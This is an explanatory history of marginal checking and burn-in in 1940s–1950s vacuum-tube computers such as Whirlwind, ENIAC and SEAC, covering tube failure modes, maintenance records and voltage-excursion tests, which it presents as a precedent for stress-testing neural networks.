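# Marginal checking and burn-in of vacuum-tube computers as a precedent for stress-testing neural networks

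## How did vacuum tubes fail, and why did it matter to a computer?

Marginal checking and burn-in are two maintenance practices from the early years of electronic computing. In marginal checking, engineers ran a test program while moving a supply voltage away from its normal value, so that weak circuits failed during the test instead of during normal work. In burn-in, they ran new parts before putting them into service, so that those with early defects failed first. Both practices suited the vacuum tube, the switching element of the large computers of the late 1940s and the 1950s. Developers of neural networks now do something that looks similar when they slightly disturb a model's inputs or internal numbers and check whether its behaviour changes. How similar it is depends on how tubes physically failed and how those failures affected a machine with thousands of them.

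### The tube as a switch

A vacuum tube is a sealed, airless bulb with a few metal parts inside. A glowing tungsten wire at the centre, called the heater, warms the cathode, a narrow nickel sleeve around it whose oxide coating gives off electrons when hot. The outermost part, the plate, carries a positive voltage that attracts the electrons, so a current flows across the vacuum. The grid, a coil of fine wire, sits between the cathode and the plate. A negative voltage on the grid repels the electrons, and if it is negative enough to reach a value called the cutoff, the current stops. A small voltage can therefore turn a larger current on or off in a fraction of a microsecond, with no moving parts. A tube with one grid is a triode, and a pentode has three, which give the designer more than one way to control the current.

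Vacuum-tube computers relied mainly on two circuits, the flip-flop and the gate. A flip-flop stores one binary digit in two tubes that hold each other in opposite states, one conducting and the other not. A gate passes a pulse only while a second signal permits it. Weik (1961), in *The ENIAC Story*, an Army history of the wartime computer ENIAC, points out that only the presence or absence of pulses represented numbers in that machine, so a moderate change in a tube's strength did not alter the result. A tube could therefore lose much of its current while its circuit still gave right answers, then weaken slightly more and cause wrong ones. Because the output did not show this decline, engineers later turned to voltage tests to detect it.

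### What went wrong inside

Some failures came from drift, a gradual change in a part's physical properties with use or age. In a tube, its plainest form was fading emission, in which the cathode's coating gave off fewer electrons and the plate current fell until the next circuit no longer registered the pulse. F. Robert Michael, a research engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, reported in *Electronics* (1947) on a microscope examination of ENIAC's failed tubes. He attributed most of the cathode damage to blisters, spots where the coating had swelled and broken away from the metal. His best guess was that the blisters were caused by gas from oil, or another processing liquid, that the factory had failed to clean out of the seam of the sleeve.

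A second slow fault, cathode interface, was especially troublesome in computers. Silicon in the nickel sleeve reacts with the oxide coating and forms a resistive layer between them, which reduces the current. The layer grows fastest in a tube that stays hot but does not conduct. Radio tubes conduct almost all the time, but a computer tube may sit at cutoff for hours because a digit does not change or the program never calls for a certain instruction. According to History of Information's *More Reliable Vacuum Tubes Designed for Digital Circuits are Produced*, such a tube passes much less current when the circuit finally switches it on.

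The fault was also erratic. In laboratory measurements for Whirlwind, a computer that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built for real-time simulation and control, the interface resistance could triple within a second after current began to flow, or fall by 20 per cent or more. The direction of the change seemed to depend partly on the tube's previous history (MIT Digital Computer Laboratory, *Project Whirlwind Summary Report No. 32*, 1952). The fault also varied by factory batch. Of three production lots of one tube type, one showed essentially no deterioration in 10,000 hours, while another developed a substantial interface layer after 1,000 to 2,000 hours (MIT Servomechanisms Laboratory, *Project Whirlwind Summary Report No. 22*, 1950).

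A tube's cutoff, the grid voltage at which it stops conducting, could also shift. If the cutoff became more negative than the voltage the circuit supplied, the tube would leak current when it should have been off.

Mechanical faults came with less warning. Some tubes shorted when thermal expansion or electrostatic attraction made two closely spaced parts touch. In others, a spot weld failed and left an open circuit. Heater wires also broke, or rubbed through their insulation and touched the cathode.

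The hardest faults to find were intermittent contacts, caused by a loose particle or a weld that held most of the time. In late 1952 the Whirlwind test shop introduced a device that tapped each tube while rotating it and lit a neon lamp if it detected a short. The lamp stayed lit until someone reset it, so even a very brief short was recorded. Most shorts lasted 100 microseconds or more. Whirlwind carried out 20,000 operations a second, or one every 50 microseconds, so a 100-microsecond short could spoil two operations and vanish, and the tube would then pass any ordinary test.

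### Thousands of parts in series

These faults mattered little in a radio. Suppose that tubes fail at 1 per cent per 1,000 hours, a good rate for the period. A radio with five tubes then loses one every 20,000 hours on average, or more than two years of continuous use. A computer with 5,000 tubes loses one every 20 hours on average.

If a machine needs all of its *n* tubes, and each fails independently at a rate *r* per hour, the machine fails at the rate *nr*, and its chance of running *t* hours without a failure is e^(−*nrt*). With 5,000 tubes at 1 per cent per 1,000 hours, *nr* is 0.05 per hour, and the chance of getting through an eight-hour shift is about 67 per cent. The chance of getting through 1,000 hours is practically zero, although any single tube has a 99 per cent chance of doing so. Neither assumption held exactly in real machines, since a batch of tubes could share a defect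 and some tubes could fail without affecting the computation under way, but designers still had to deal with a failure rate that grew with the number of tubes.

The Ballistic Research Laboratories' *Survey of Domestic Electronic Digital Computing Systems* (1955), an Army catalogue of American computers, lists tube counts from about 100 for the LGP-30 to 28,759 for RCA's BIZMAC. At the same failure rate of 1 per cent per 1,000 hours, the LGP-30 would lose a tube every 1,000 hours and BIZMAC would lose one every three and a half hours. Whirlwind, which had 7,200 tubes by then, would lose one every 14 hours.

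The harm from an interruption depended on the work. A physicist could run a calculation again, but Whirlwind's designers had air traffic control in mind. In *The Whirlwind I computer*, Everett (1951) wrote that property and perhaps many lives would depend on such a system. He argued that detecting an error would not be enough, because a human operator probably could not take over in an emergency. He expected a good machine of the day to average 5 to 10 hours between random failures, or on the order of a billion operations. That was far too unreliable for some control work, so he proposed running three or more identical computers in parallel, each of which would still have to fail rarely.

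### Whirlwind's records, 1948 to 1952

The Whirlwind engineers logged every tube they removed, with its age and the reason. By the end of 1952 the machine had been powered on for 15,891 hours, and the MIT Digital Computer Laboratory published the whole history. The machine's three main tube types were the 7AD7, a pentode bought from ordinary commercial production; the 7AK7, a gate tube that a manufacturer had developed specially for Whirlwind; and the 6SN7GT, a common double triode. Their failure rates, in per cent per 1,000 hours, were as follows:

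| Tube type | To August 1951 | Early 1952 (Q1) | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7AD7 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 7AK7 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 6SN7GT | 0.9 | 2.25 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

At the last quarter's rate, the 2,010 tubes of type 7AD7 alone produced about 50 failures per 1,000 hours, or one every 20 hours. Maintenance tests caught some of these before they upset a calculation.

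The two pentodes, the 7AD7 and the 7AK7, failed in different ways. Changes in characteristics, mainly low plate current and shifted cutoff, accounted for about twice as many 7AD7 failures as mechanical faults did, and the failures peaked between 2,000 and 3,000 hours of service. Mechanical faults, chiefly shorts, accounted for more than two-thirds of 7AK7 failures, and many more of these tubes failed in the first 1,000 hours than in any later interval of the same length. Failures of the 6SN7GT were split about evenly between the two causes.

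Failure counts by age can mislead because the machine grew during the count. It held 1,462 tubes of type 7AD7 in early 1950 and 2,010 at the end of 1952, so more tubes had passed through their first thousand hours than through their tenth, and early failures would look numerous even if age made no difference. This growth cannot explain why 7AD7 failures peaked later, after a period with fewer failures, but it may somewhat exaggerate the 7AK7's early losses. Even so, 7AD7s mostly wore out, while 7AK7s mostly broke, and did so early if at all. A test for weakening would therefore help more with the 7AD7, and a trial run before service (burn-in) would help more with the 7AK7.

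For an earlier test rig the project had handled the problem of age properly. This was a five-digit multiplier, a prototype of Whirlwind's arithmetic section, which engineers ran for years as a life test. For each interval of tube age they divided the number of tubes that reached the end of the interval by the number that had entered it, leaving out tubes still partway through. The product of these ratios,

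A_n = 100 × S_1 × S_2 × … × S_n,

gives the percentage of tubes surviving *n* intervals, and replacements count alongside the original set. By this method more than 65 per cent of both pentode types were still in service after 10,000 hours. The MIT Servomechanisms Laboratory found the result encouraging, because the received opinion was that commercial tubes would not last that long.

These failure rates depended on more than the tube, because a tube "failed" when it no longer satisfied its circuit or a limit on the test bench, and both could change. The 7AD7's rate fell sharply at the start of 1952, after engineers changed how they checked the flip-flops, where most 7AD7 failures occurred. A cluster of failures appeared among 6AK5 tubes at 10,000 to 11,000 hours because technicians had retested those tubes just before replacing them with another type, and found the weak ones all at once.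 The 6AG7 had a lower failure rate than the 7AD7, 2 per cent against about 3, but no 6AG7 was used in a flip-flop, and in similar circuits the 7AD7 seemed to last longer. The 7AK7 and 6SN7GT each had only 5 to 10 failures in a typical quarter. The expected scatter for random events of this kind is about the square root of the count, so a drop from nine failures in one quarter to six in the next would not be evidence of improvement.

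Very few heaters burned out. The engineers attributed this to raising and lowering the heater voltage slowly, over five minutes, whenever they turned the machine on or off. But nobody had data on a similar machine, with equivalent tubes, that went without the slow cycling, and the engineers wrote that conclusions were risky "in the absence of a control". They said only that the practice did no harm and might do considerable good. Another possible explanation, also in their report, is that Whirlwind held its heater voltages steady to within a tenth of a volt, which could have prevented burnouts by itself.

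### ENIAC

ENIAC, which the University of Pennsylvania completed for the Army in 1945, had 18,800 tubes by Michael's count. At first its operators switched the heaters off at night, and many tubes then developed shorts between heater and cathode. Cold tungsten has a low resistance, and Michael's group measured a starting current about four times the normal one. About two tubes failed with each shutdown, so the operators began leaving the heaters on around the clock. Meanwhile, the group put 400 tubes on a rack, half 6L6 and half 6SN7, and cycled them on and off for eight months. Half of each type got the full voltage at once, and the other half got it in gradual steps. The tubes started gradually failed at much the same rate as those started at full voltage.

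That result weakens the case for slow cycling but doesn't settle the question for Whirlwind, which used other tube types and a different schedule. Still, it is the only direct comparison of the two methods in these records, and it contradicted the engineers' expectations.

ENIAC's chief engineer, J. Presper Eckert, had tried to make the machine reliable mainly by running parts far below their limits. Plate voltage was 50 per cent of the maximum rating and plate current 25 per cent, while the heaters ran at about 95 per cent of their rated voltage. The circuits allowed for a 50 per cent variation in most tubes' cutoff. Technicians tested every tube before accepting it and rejected about 5 per cent. Later accounts get some of these details wrong. The University of Pennsylvania's web page *J. Presper Eckert* has the tubes running at a quarter of their normal voltage, which looks like Michael's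 figure for current misapplied to voltage.

In the year to November 1946, with the heaters on for 7,000 hours, the staff removed 644 tubes. This was about 0.5 per cent of the machine's tubes per 1,000 hours, or one tube every 11 hours. Open or damaged heaters accounted for 270 of them and damaged cathodes for 150. Near-shorts, broken welds and burned-out shorts made up most of the rest. Much of the heater trouble came from straight heater wire whose insulation cracked when the factory folded it. The 6SA7, which had a twisted heater, made up 14 per cent of the machine's tubes but had no open-heater failures.

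The 6AC7 performed worst, making up under 3 per cent of the tubes but 17 per cent of the removals. It was used as an input amplifier where the cutoff was critical, and the engineers could allow only half a volt of variation. Again the circuit had as much to do with the failures as the tube. In a 1956 speech quoted in *Getting the Most Out of Vacuum Tubes*, J. M. Bridges, a senior electronics official at the US Defense Department, said that tube failures in two equally complex pieces of equipment could differ by up to a factor of ten, entirely because of engineering design. That fits Eckert's experience, though Eckert had no control either, since nobody built a second ENIAC and ran it at full ratings.

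Secondary sources disagree widely on how often tubes failed. *J. Presper Eckert*, a memorial tribute (Beranek, 2002), gives each tube a life of about 2,500 hours. At that rate, ENIAC's 18,000 tubes would have produced a failure about every eight minutes, and the machine could hardly have finished a problem. Michael's count implies some 200,000 tube-hours of service per removal, about eighty times as much. The Computer History Museum's *ENIAC* says the machine lost a tube "roughly every day or two", and that repairs took as little as 15 minutes once the staff had gained experience. This failure rate is lower than the nearly two a day Michael recorded, but he counted every tube removed, including those replaced during a thorough overhaul in August 1946, and the museum may be describing a later period. For the first year, his tally is the most reliable of these figures.

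Even so, Weik describes long stoppages and short error-free runs in ENIAC's first years at the Army's proving ground in Aberdeen, Maryland, where it resumed work in August 1947. *Systematization of Tube Surveillance in Large-Scale Computers* (Spence, 1951) reports that vacuum tubes caused 90 per cent of the interruptions in service. From 1950 the staff kept a punched-card record of every tube in the machine. In 1955, ENIAC's last year, the Army survey listed it with 17,468 tubes and an average error-free run of 5.6 hours. It delivered 113 good hours a week out of 164 attempted.

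### The learned component

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, its weights, instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Its input is also numbers, such as the brightness of each dot in a picture. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products, passes each sum through a simple fixed function and sends the results to the next layer. The last layer's numbers are the answer. A training algorithm sets the weights by comparing the network's answers on example data with the desired ones, shifting every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeating this a great many times. After training, developers normally hold the weights fixed while the inputs keep changing, such as a photograph in poor light or a question in unfamiliar wording. A 7AD7 tube that had sat at cutoff for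 2,000 hours had changed since it left the factory, but a weight is the same number after 2,000 hours of use unless the hardware that stores it fails.

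## How did marginal checking find weak tubes?

Marginal checking made a weakening tube produce its first wrong answers early, when they did no harm. J. Melvin Jones explained the method in the trade magazine Computers and Automation (1955). He called a circuit marginal if it still worked but had defects likely to make it fail soon. Overload, he wrote, makes such defects more pronounced. A car whose engine misses on one cylinder may carry a passenger, but it stalls when pulling a trailer. Engineers overloaded a computer circuit by changing its supply voltage. For a circuit that normally ran on 100 volts, a change to 80 or 120 volts was a 20 per cent excursion. The largest excursion at which the circuit still worked correctly was its operating margin.

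### The procedure

The maintenance staff first ran a test calculation with a known answer, keeping every voltage at its normal value. If the answer was wrong, the machine had an ordinary breakdown, and Jones advised repairing that first, since making a second circuit fail would make the first harder to find. If the answer was right, they applied an excursion to one group of circuits and ran the calculation again. A wrong answer this time meant that the group contained a marginal circuit. Otherwise, they moved on to the next group.

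The staff then had to find the weak component among thousands. Jones divided an imaginary computer into four equipment groups (memory, control, arithmetic and input-output) and each of these into six subgroups of circuits that worked together on some function. Different types of circuit also ran on different supply lines, for instance at 90, 150 or 250 volts. The staff first tested a whole equipment group on all its voltages at once. When the calculation failed, they tested that group's six subgroups one at a time, and then tested the subgroup that failed on one voltage at a time. With three supply voltages there are 4 × 6 × 3 = 72 combinations of group, subgroup and voltage, but locating a single marginal circuit this way takes at most 4 + 6 + 3 = 13 runs. A technician then searched the few remaining circuits by hand.

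Jones illustrated the result with three circuits that were all supposed to tolerate an excursion of 40 per cent in either direction. Circuit A is healthy. At 40 per cent it is on the verge of failing, but it still works. Circuit B has some defects and works at normal voltage, but it fails at 40 per cent in one direction while passing in the other. Some defects show up when the voltage is too low and others when it is too high, so the staff had to try both. Circuit C has severe defects and fails at a slight change. It already works only intermittently, and Jones thought it the hardest kind to find by ordinary troubleshooting, because it would spoil a calculation and then behave perfectly when the engineer came to look. (The printed article has B and C not failing the test, an obvious misprint.)

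The Danish astronomer Peter Naur (1954), who toured computer laboratories in three countries for *A View of Computers of 1952*, described behaviour like circuit C's. He thought ageing parts caused the most difficult faults, because at a certain stage they fail only a small fraction of the times they have to act. Suppose a circuit acts in every one of Whirlwind's 20,000 operations a second and fails once in ten million operations. It will cause an error about every eight minutes, but a ten-second test at normal voltage has only a 2 per cent chance of catching it. If a voltage excursion raises the failure rate to one in ten thousand, a ten-second test will produce about 20 errors.

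Jones took a right answer to the test calculation as a sign that the circuits under excursion were good, but that follows only if the calculation used those circuits as real work would. Maurice Wilkes, who led the building of the EDSAC computer at the University of Cambridge, said at a conference in December 1951 that a short test problem could use every instruction and succeed while a longer problem failed (American Institute of Electrical Engineers, *Review of Electronic Digital Computers*, 1952). He explained that a machine could meet far more combinations of numbers and timings than any test could try, and that in theory nobody was ever justified in declaring a machine to be in perfect order. His group's most rigorous test was a program that David Wheeler had written to find out whether a certain large number was prime. An excursion makes a circuit more likely to fail when the test uses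 it, but it cannot expose a weak circuit that the test leaves idle.

### Where to set the limit

Jones treated the size of the excursion as the central problem of the method. The limit had to be a value at which a good circuit would work as prescribed and a poor one would always fail. The excursion also had to be harmless, since a voltage that damaged sound parts would create the faults the test was meant to find. Jones conceded that avoiding damage sometimes meant compromising on the best test.

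The rule can be written as an inequality. Let *G* be the smallest operating margin of any good circuit, *P* the largest margin of any poor one, and *D* the smallest excursion that does damage. The excursion *e* must then satisfy

*P* < *e* < *G* and *e* < *D*.

Such a value exists only if every poor circuit has a smaller margin than every good one and the poor ones fail before anything burns out. The margins of Jones's A, B and C are clearly separated, but real circuits lose their margin gradually, so someone has to decide how much loss makes a circuit poor. A single limit for many different circuits will reject some that have years of service left or pass some that will fail within weeks.

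Engineers also had to define "working", because a flip-flop may switch to the correct state too late, or an amplifier may put out a pulse too weak to operate the next circuit. Jones wrote that on a test bench an engineer could require the output pulse to fall between a stated minimum and maximum, but that inside the computer each circuit was connected to many others and hard to measure alone. The staff therefore had to rely on the answer to the calculation.

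### Whirlwind's system

Engineers at MIT avoided the problem of a single limit by giving each supply line its own. Daggett and Rich described the arrangement in *Diagnostic Programs and Marginal Checking in Whirlwind I Computer* (1953), after four years of maintaining the machine. The designers had built marginal checking into the wiring that distributed power. They divided the computer into about 200 sections whose voltage an operator could vary separately, and as far as possible they put circuits that depended on one another into different sections. When a test failed, the section whose voltage was being varied was therefore a good guide to the location of the fault.

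Whirlwind used eight built-in alarms instead of comparing answers, and any of them stopped the computer. The most widely used alarm checked the transfer of numbers between registers, the circuits that each hold one number. A special register received every transferred number twice, once directly and once through the register it had been sent to, and the alarm went off if the two copies differed. The engineers also put as many checking instructions as they could into the test programs, so that the machine would execute no more than a few instructions between an error and the alarm. Jones's staff would learn of an error only at the end of a calculation, whereas an alarm in Whirlwind stopped the machine close to the point of failure, with indicator lights showing the state of its flip-flops.

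The staff ran these checks every day in a fixed order. The first program tested the central control and used as little of the other equipment as possible. The next programs tested the arithmetic circuits, then storage, and finally the input and output equipment. Each test could safely use the parts that had already passed.

In automatic mode, the equipment applied an excursion to each supply line in turn. Operators had set each excursion 10 per cent below the largest that the line's circuits could tolerate. If a line had last failed at 40 volts from normal, for example, they set its excursion to 36. An alarm meant that the line had lost more than a tenth of its margin since the last setting. The operator then found the new failure point by hand, reset the excursion to 10 per cent below it and wrote the new value on the line's record sheet. Lines that had not changed needed no entry. Routine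 checking took about 12 hours a week, or roughly half a minute per line per day.

An alarm during the daily run did not normally lead to a repair. Unless the drop was abnormally large, the engineers left the circuit alone until a weekly maintenance period, when they attended to every line whose margin was approaching a dangerously low value. Whirlwind therefore had two limits, where Jones had one. The engineers used the preset excursion, which they reset as a circuit's failure point changed, to detect change, and a fixed "danger point" for each line to decide when to act. They needed the danger point because, without it, an operator who kept resetting the excursion to 10 per cent below the latest failure point could have let a circuit's margin fall to zero through a series of small drops.

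### The record of line 268

Daggett and Rich showed their audience a typical record sheet, for line 268, which had a danger point of 12 volts. It gives the excursions in volts below and above the normal supply:

| Date | Below normal | Above normal |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 1951 | 31 | 40 |
| 8 January 1952 | 31 | 36 |
| 2 April 1952 | 30 | 40 |
| 24 September 1952 | 20 | 40 |
| 18 December 1952 | 12 | 40 |
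| 3 January 1953, after replacing two tubes | 30 | 40 |

The margin below normal hardly changed for seven months, then fell by a third in the next six, reaching the danger point by December. Replacing two tubes restored it almost completely. The computer could use these circuits normally during the decline because they still had some margin at normal voltage. The recorded figures slightly understate that margin because they are the excursions that the operators set. Circuits with a recorded margin of 12 volts actually failed at about 13.

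The margin above normal voltage was the same at the end as at the start, so the trouble appeared only when the voltage was low, as one would expect of tubes that no longer passed enough current. If the engineers had only raised the voltage, the test would have shown no problem with line 268 on the day it reached its danger point.

The recorded margin fell by 8 volts in the 85 days between 24 September and 18 December, a little under a tenth of a volt per day. At that rate, the remaining 12 volts would have lasted another four months. Even at ten times that rate, they would have lasted nearly two weeks, enough time for a weekly repair session.

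The decline was probably less smooth than this average suggests. Under the 10 per cent rule, if the margin had shrunk steadily and operators had tested it daily, it would have set off an alarm each time it lost another tenth. Falling from 31 volts to 12 that way would take nine entries (31 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 12), but the sheet has three. If the operators tested this line daily, its circuits passed at 30 volts on 23 September and failed at about 22 the next day. Perhaps the slide left out some entries, or this line did not get its full test every day. But a sudden drop is also plausible, because cathode interface behaved erratically in Whirlwind's own laboratory measurements. A danger point of 12 volts at least left room for another drop of about 8 volts.

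### Why the engineers tested so often

Frequent tests suited slow decline. If the excursion is *e* volts and the margin shrinks by *v* volts a day, the circuit starts to fail the test *e*/*v* days before it would fail in normal work, so any test repeated at shorter intervals will catch it. With a 20-volt excursion and line 268's rate of decline, *e*/*v* is about seven months, so with daily testing there are about 200 chances to catch the decline.

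Ralph Slutz, an engineer at the National Bureau of Standards in Washington, argued in the American Institute of Electrical Engineers volume that a computer could be reliable without parts that would each last for many thousands of hours. Designers tended to assume such parts were necessary, but Slutz thought them only desirable. If a few minutes of testing could pick out every part likely to fail in the next half day, the staff could run the test twice a day and the computer would perform well. He argued that replacing every tube after 1,000 hours would add only modestly to the cost of running a large machine, provided that the tubes were certain to work until then. He thought it mattered most that failures could be predicted, and he singled out tubes that shorted suddenly or whose heaters broke as "difficult to live with".

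Marginal checking gives no advance warning of a short. A loose particle can sit in a tube without changing its current or narrowing its margin. When the particle bridges two electrodes, the margin drops to zero at once, so *e*/*v* is zero and no schedule of checks is frequent enough. The test can find the fault only if the short occurs during the test. If a machine runs around the clock and is routinely checked for about 12 hours of the 168-hour week, the chance of that is about 7 per cent. Whirlwind's staff instead looked for shorts by tapping the tubes.

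### Plate, grid or heater?

Daggett and Rich state that Whirlwind's engineers did marginal checking by varying certain direct-current supply voltages rather than those of the heaters. Norman Taylor, also of MIT, gave the details in answer to a question at the 1951 conference. In a pentode, they varied the voltage on the screen, the grid that helps to draw electrons towards the plate. Taylor called the screen voltage "about the nicest variable when you are using pentode tubes". In a triode, which has no screen, they varied the plate voltage.

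Lowering either voltage reduces the current through the tube, which is roughly what aging does. A tube with plenty of emission still works at the lower current, but a worn tube's pulse becomes too weak for the next circuit. Raising the voltage makes a tube harder to shut off, which exposes tubes whose cutoff has shifted. Because the tube stayed in its socket, changing the voltage also tested everything connected to it. According to Taylor, this found failing crystal diodes as well as failing tubes in Whirlwind's early flip-flops.

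Marginal checking also found faults that had nothing to do with age. Daggett and Rich described an electronic switch with eight flip-flops of a new design, which the engineers installed after exhaustive bench tests. In the computer, the flip-flops had low margins, and the switch failed several times within a week. A redesigned version with wide margins had run for about six months without a failure. On another occasion, the engineers rerouted some cables to feed a control pulse to new equipment. The logic stayed the same, but the pulse arrived at a slightly different time, and several margins fell. A margin depends on the whole circuit and its surroundings, so it can be too small even when the tubes are in perfect condition.

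The staff of SEAC, a computer that the National Bureau of Standards built for its own use and put into service in May 1950, tested both circuits and heaters, so the two methods can be compared directly. Its engineers had designed the circuits to tolerate a 10 per cent change in voltage, and they checked that tolerance once a week (National Bureau of Standards, 1955). They could vary all eight supply voltages but usually needed to vary only two, the −10 and +4 volt lines. Positive pulses started from the −10 volt line, so a typical pulse of about 17 volts rose to +7 volts. Lowering the line to −12 volts meant that the same pulse reached only +5 volts and had less effect on the grid of the next tube. Raising the +4 volt line similarly weakened the negative pulses, which held gates shut. Each adjustment weakened every pulse of one kind throughout the machine, and the weakest stage failed first.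 The engineers could also test one section at a time by holding the voltage constant elsewhere, but they did not automate the switching as MIT had, because they thought automation would be complex and add little.

The staff did the heater test outside the machine. About every three months they pulled each tube and measured its plate current with the heater at its normal 6.3 volts and then at 5.7. A fresh cathode gives off more electrons than the tube needs, so it can cool a little without much loss of current. A worn cathode lacks that surplus, so its current drops more when it cools. From September 1951 the staff rejected any tube whose current fell by 25 per cent or more.

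The test was first used to make sure that a tube would work in any socket. Heater voltage varied across SEAC, and Slutz told the 1951 conference that tubes at the bottom of a rack got about 6.3 volts and those at the very top as little as 5.9. A tube that passed at 5.7 volts would therefore work anywhere in the machine. The staff also hoped the test would warn them that a tube would soon become too weak. Later they brought the heater voltage to within 3 per cent of normal throughout the machine, so the test was no longer needed for its first purpose, but tubes continued to fail it, and by the Bureau's count it accounted for about 55 per cent of all tube rejections.

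The National Bureau of Standards examined 50 tubes from the machine's early days, all rejected after 10,000 to 12,000 hours. The typical tube crossed the 25 per cent line about two inspections, or six months, before its plate current might be expected to fall to 25 milliamperes, the lowest value the circuits allowed. That seems a useful warning, but individual tubes differed in their sensitivity by more than a factor of ten. In a second group of 42 tubes, measured when the staff rejected them, 32 had fallen below the current limit and 10 had not. The heater test alone would have caught 21 of the 32 weak tubes, but it would also have rejected 5 of the 10 that still had enough current.

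The Bureau's engineers accepted that tubes became more sensitive to heater voltage with age. But they could not see any special warning in this sensitivity shortly before a serious loss of current, and they "temporarily abandoned" the test. They also admitted that they had not run a controlled experiment, since they had been removing tubes to keep a computer running. Still, their figures are a reason not to assume that whatever fails under a disturbance is about to fail without it, because some cathodes with a good deal of life left also react more strongly to a cooler heater.

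The voltages that the two laboratories varied, and the effect of each, were as follows:

| Voltage varied | Machine | Immediate effect | Weakness exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen (pentodes) or plate (triodes) | Whirlwind, tubes in place | More or less current through the tube | Weak tubes, shifted cutoff, poor diodes, badly designed circuits |
| Lines at −10 and +4 volts | SEAC, tubes in place | Weaker pulses at the next tube's grid | Stages with too little pulse strength |
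| Heater | SEAC, tubes removed | Cooler cathode | Cathodes with little emission to spare |

The direct-current supplies were also more practical to vary, because a supply line can change almost at once while a cathode needs time to cool and warm up again. Whirlwind's operators had about half a minute for each line. Its engineers switched the heaters slowly, which shows that they were also reluctant to disturb them at all.

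Yet SEAC's staff did not think marginal checking could replace measurements on individual tubes. They ran their tubes so that the output pulse stayed nearly constant as emission declined and then, in Slutz's account, became unacceptable quite suddenly. Bench measurements could track the decline during the long period when the pulse looked normal, while marginal checking showed whether the circuit as a whole still had any margin. Slutz considered both desirable for circuits like SEAC's.

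As well as varying voltage, Taylor's group sometimes changed the pulse rate to check whether a circuit recovered quickly enough between pulses. They also checked the‌ state of an electron gun's cathode in the storage tubes by timing how long the gun took to charge a surface. Taylor thought that "almost anything you measure you can automatize" and use for marginal checking.

### EDSAC and SAGE

Cambridge took up marginal checking later. EDSAC, with about 3,000 tubes, had been running since 1949, and many of its faults came from parts working too close to their limits. The staff fixed these faults by adjusting an amplifier, and Wilkes took this as a sign that some of the circuits were not well designed. When an engineer from the National Bureau of Standards asked him about routine checks in December 1951, he said EDSAC had no organized system, but he would want marginal checking in a new machine.

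EDSAC had a marginal checking procedure by July 1952, and *Marginal Testing on EDSAC* (Kaye, 1952) lists the 50 attenuators it used. Ernest Kaye was an engineer on LEO, the office computer that the catering company J. Lyons was developing from EDSAC's design. An attenuator weakens a signal by a chosen amount, so the Cambridge engineers presumably reduced the pulses themselves, whereas Whirlwind's engineers shifted the supply voltage. Attenuators give a similar test without special power wiring, but one has to be placed wherever a pulse needs weakening, and EDSAC had only one for every 60 of its 3,000 tubes.

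John Pinkerton, another LEO engineer, visited Cambridge on 22 August, six weeks after the date of Kaye's report. In *Notes on a Visit by Mr Pinkerton to the Mathematical Laboratory*, Pinkerton (1952) reported that the staff had already changed the procedure because it was "too cumbersome". He also noted that marginal testing needed a large number of test points and that the manufacturer Ferranti was experimenting with its own procedures. People skip tests that take too much labour, so the automatic sequence at MIT had a clear advantage.

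The air-defence system SAGE automated marginal checking further. Its computer, the AN/FSQ-7, was a successor to Whirlwind that IBM built for the US Air Force. On Whirlwind, an operator preset the excursions, and the checking equipment then stepped through the lines. *Reliability of an Air Defense Computing System* (Astrahan and Walters, 1956) explained that the AN/FSQ-7's program controlled the marginal checking system and that preventive testing could run completely automatically. A program could thus apply an excursion, run a test under it and go on to the next without waiting for an operator.

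Jones had already described a system of this kind in April 1955, without naming the machine. It fed in the extra voltage through amplidynes, electric generators whose output a small control signal can adjust, and could narrow the search for a marginal circuit to half a dozen candidates. He called automatic control of the voltage changes the first step towards a self-repairing machine. He also mentioned much simpler installations, where the staff turned the main power supply up and down. This revealed many deteriorated circuits, although it could not show where they were.

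### Who invented it?

Jay Forrester, who directed the Whirlwind project, and his team often get the credit for inventing marginal checking. The case for crediting them is that they built it thoroughly into their machine. They designed the power wiring and divided the computer into sections to support it, and they kept a running record for every line. At the 1951 conference, Taylor called the procedure an integral part of the Whirlwind system and "a definite must" for large machines.

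He did not claim to be describing something new, however. At the same conference, Slutz described SEAC's marginal tests as an ordinary part of its maintenance, and one of Slutz's colleagues asked Wilkes about a "marginal checking scheme" as if the audience already knew the term. Daggett and Rich did not claim the method was new either, fifteen months later. Astrahan and Walters were writing about a machine descended from Whirlwind, so they had good reason to mention it if MIT had invented the method. They wrote instead that varying the supply voltages had "for some time" been a means of maintaining electronic systems in general, and presented program control as the innovation.

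So at least two American laboratories were using the method by the end of 1951, and neither claimed in these papers to have invented it. Its simplest form needs only an adjustable power supply, so several groups may well have invented it independently. Forrester's team has a much stronger claim to the systematic version, which had a separate limit for each line and ran automatically every day.

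## What did burn-in remove before tubes went into service?

Burn-in removed tubes with manufacturing defects that would have stopped the computer early in their service. Engineers did it once, before installation, whereas marginal checking continued as long as a tube was in the machine. Burn-in could also catch some of the shorts and open circuits that, as Daggett and Rich acknowledged, marginal checking could not prevent. Many of these came from a bad weld or a loose particle already in the tube when it left the factory, so a trial run had some chance of provoking them.

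Tube engineers also called burn-in "aging" or "preburning". They kept the heaters on for a fixed number of hours, with or without drawing current through the tube, and sometimes vibrated it. Chip makers later took up the practice.

### The bathtub curve

Burn-in depends on how the hazard rate changes with age. The hazard rate is the chance that a surviving part fails in the next unit of time. For many products it starts high, falls to a low level, stays there for a long time and rises again as the parts wear out. Engineers call this pattern the bathtub curve.

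J. A. Goetz and H. J. Geisler of IBM found two of these phases in a single tube type. Their laboratory followed some 230,000 tubes and diodes in IBM machines and recorded when and in which socket each failed part had served. They presented the results in December 1953 (*Proceedings of the Eastern Joint Computer Conference*, 1954). Over 8,000 hours, 65 per cent of failures in the 5844, a long-life computer tube, came from low plate current, 23 per cent from mechanical faults and 12 per cent from shifted cutoff. Mechanical faults caused a very large share of the first failures, while low current caused most of those after 1,000 hours. The same tube type could therefore need both burn-in and marginal checking.

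Robert Tomer wrote in *Getting the Most Out of Vacuum Tubes* that the vast majority of sudden failures occurred in the first hundred hours, and that they became rare after 500 to 1,000 hours. The longer a tube had been in use, the less likely it was to fail suddenly, because the tubes with defects such as bad welds had mostly failed already.

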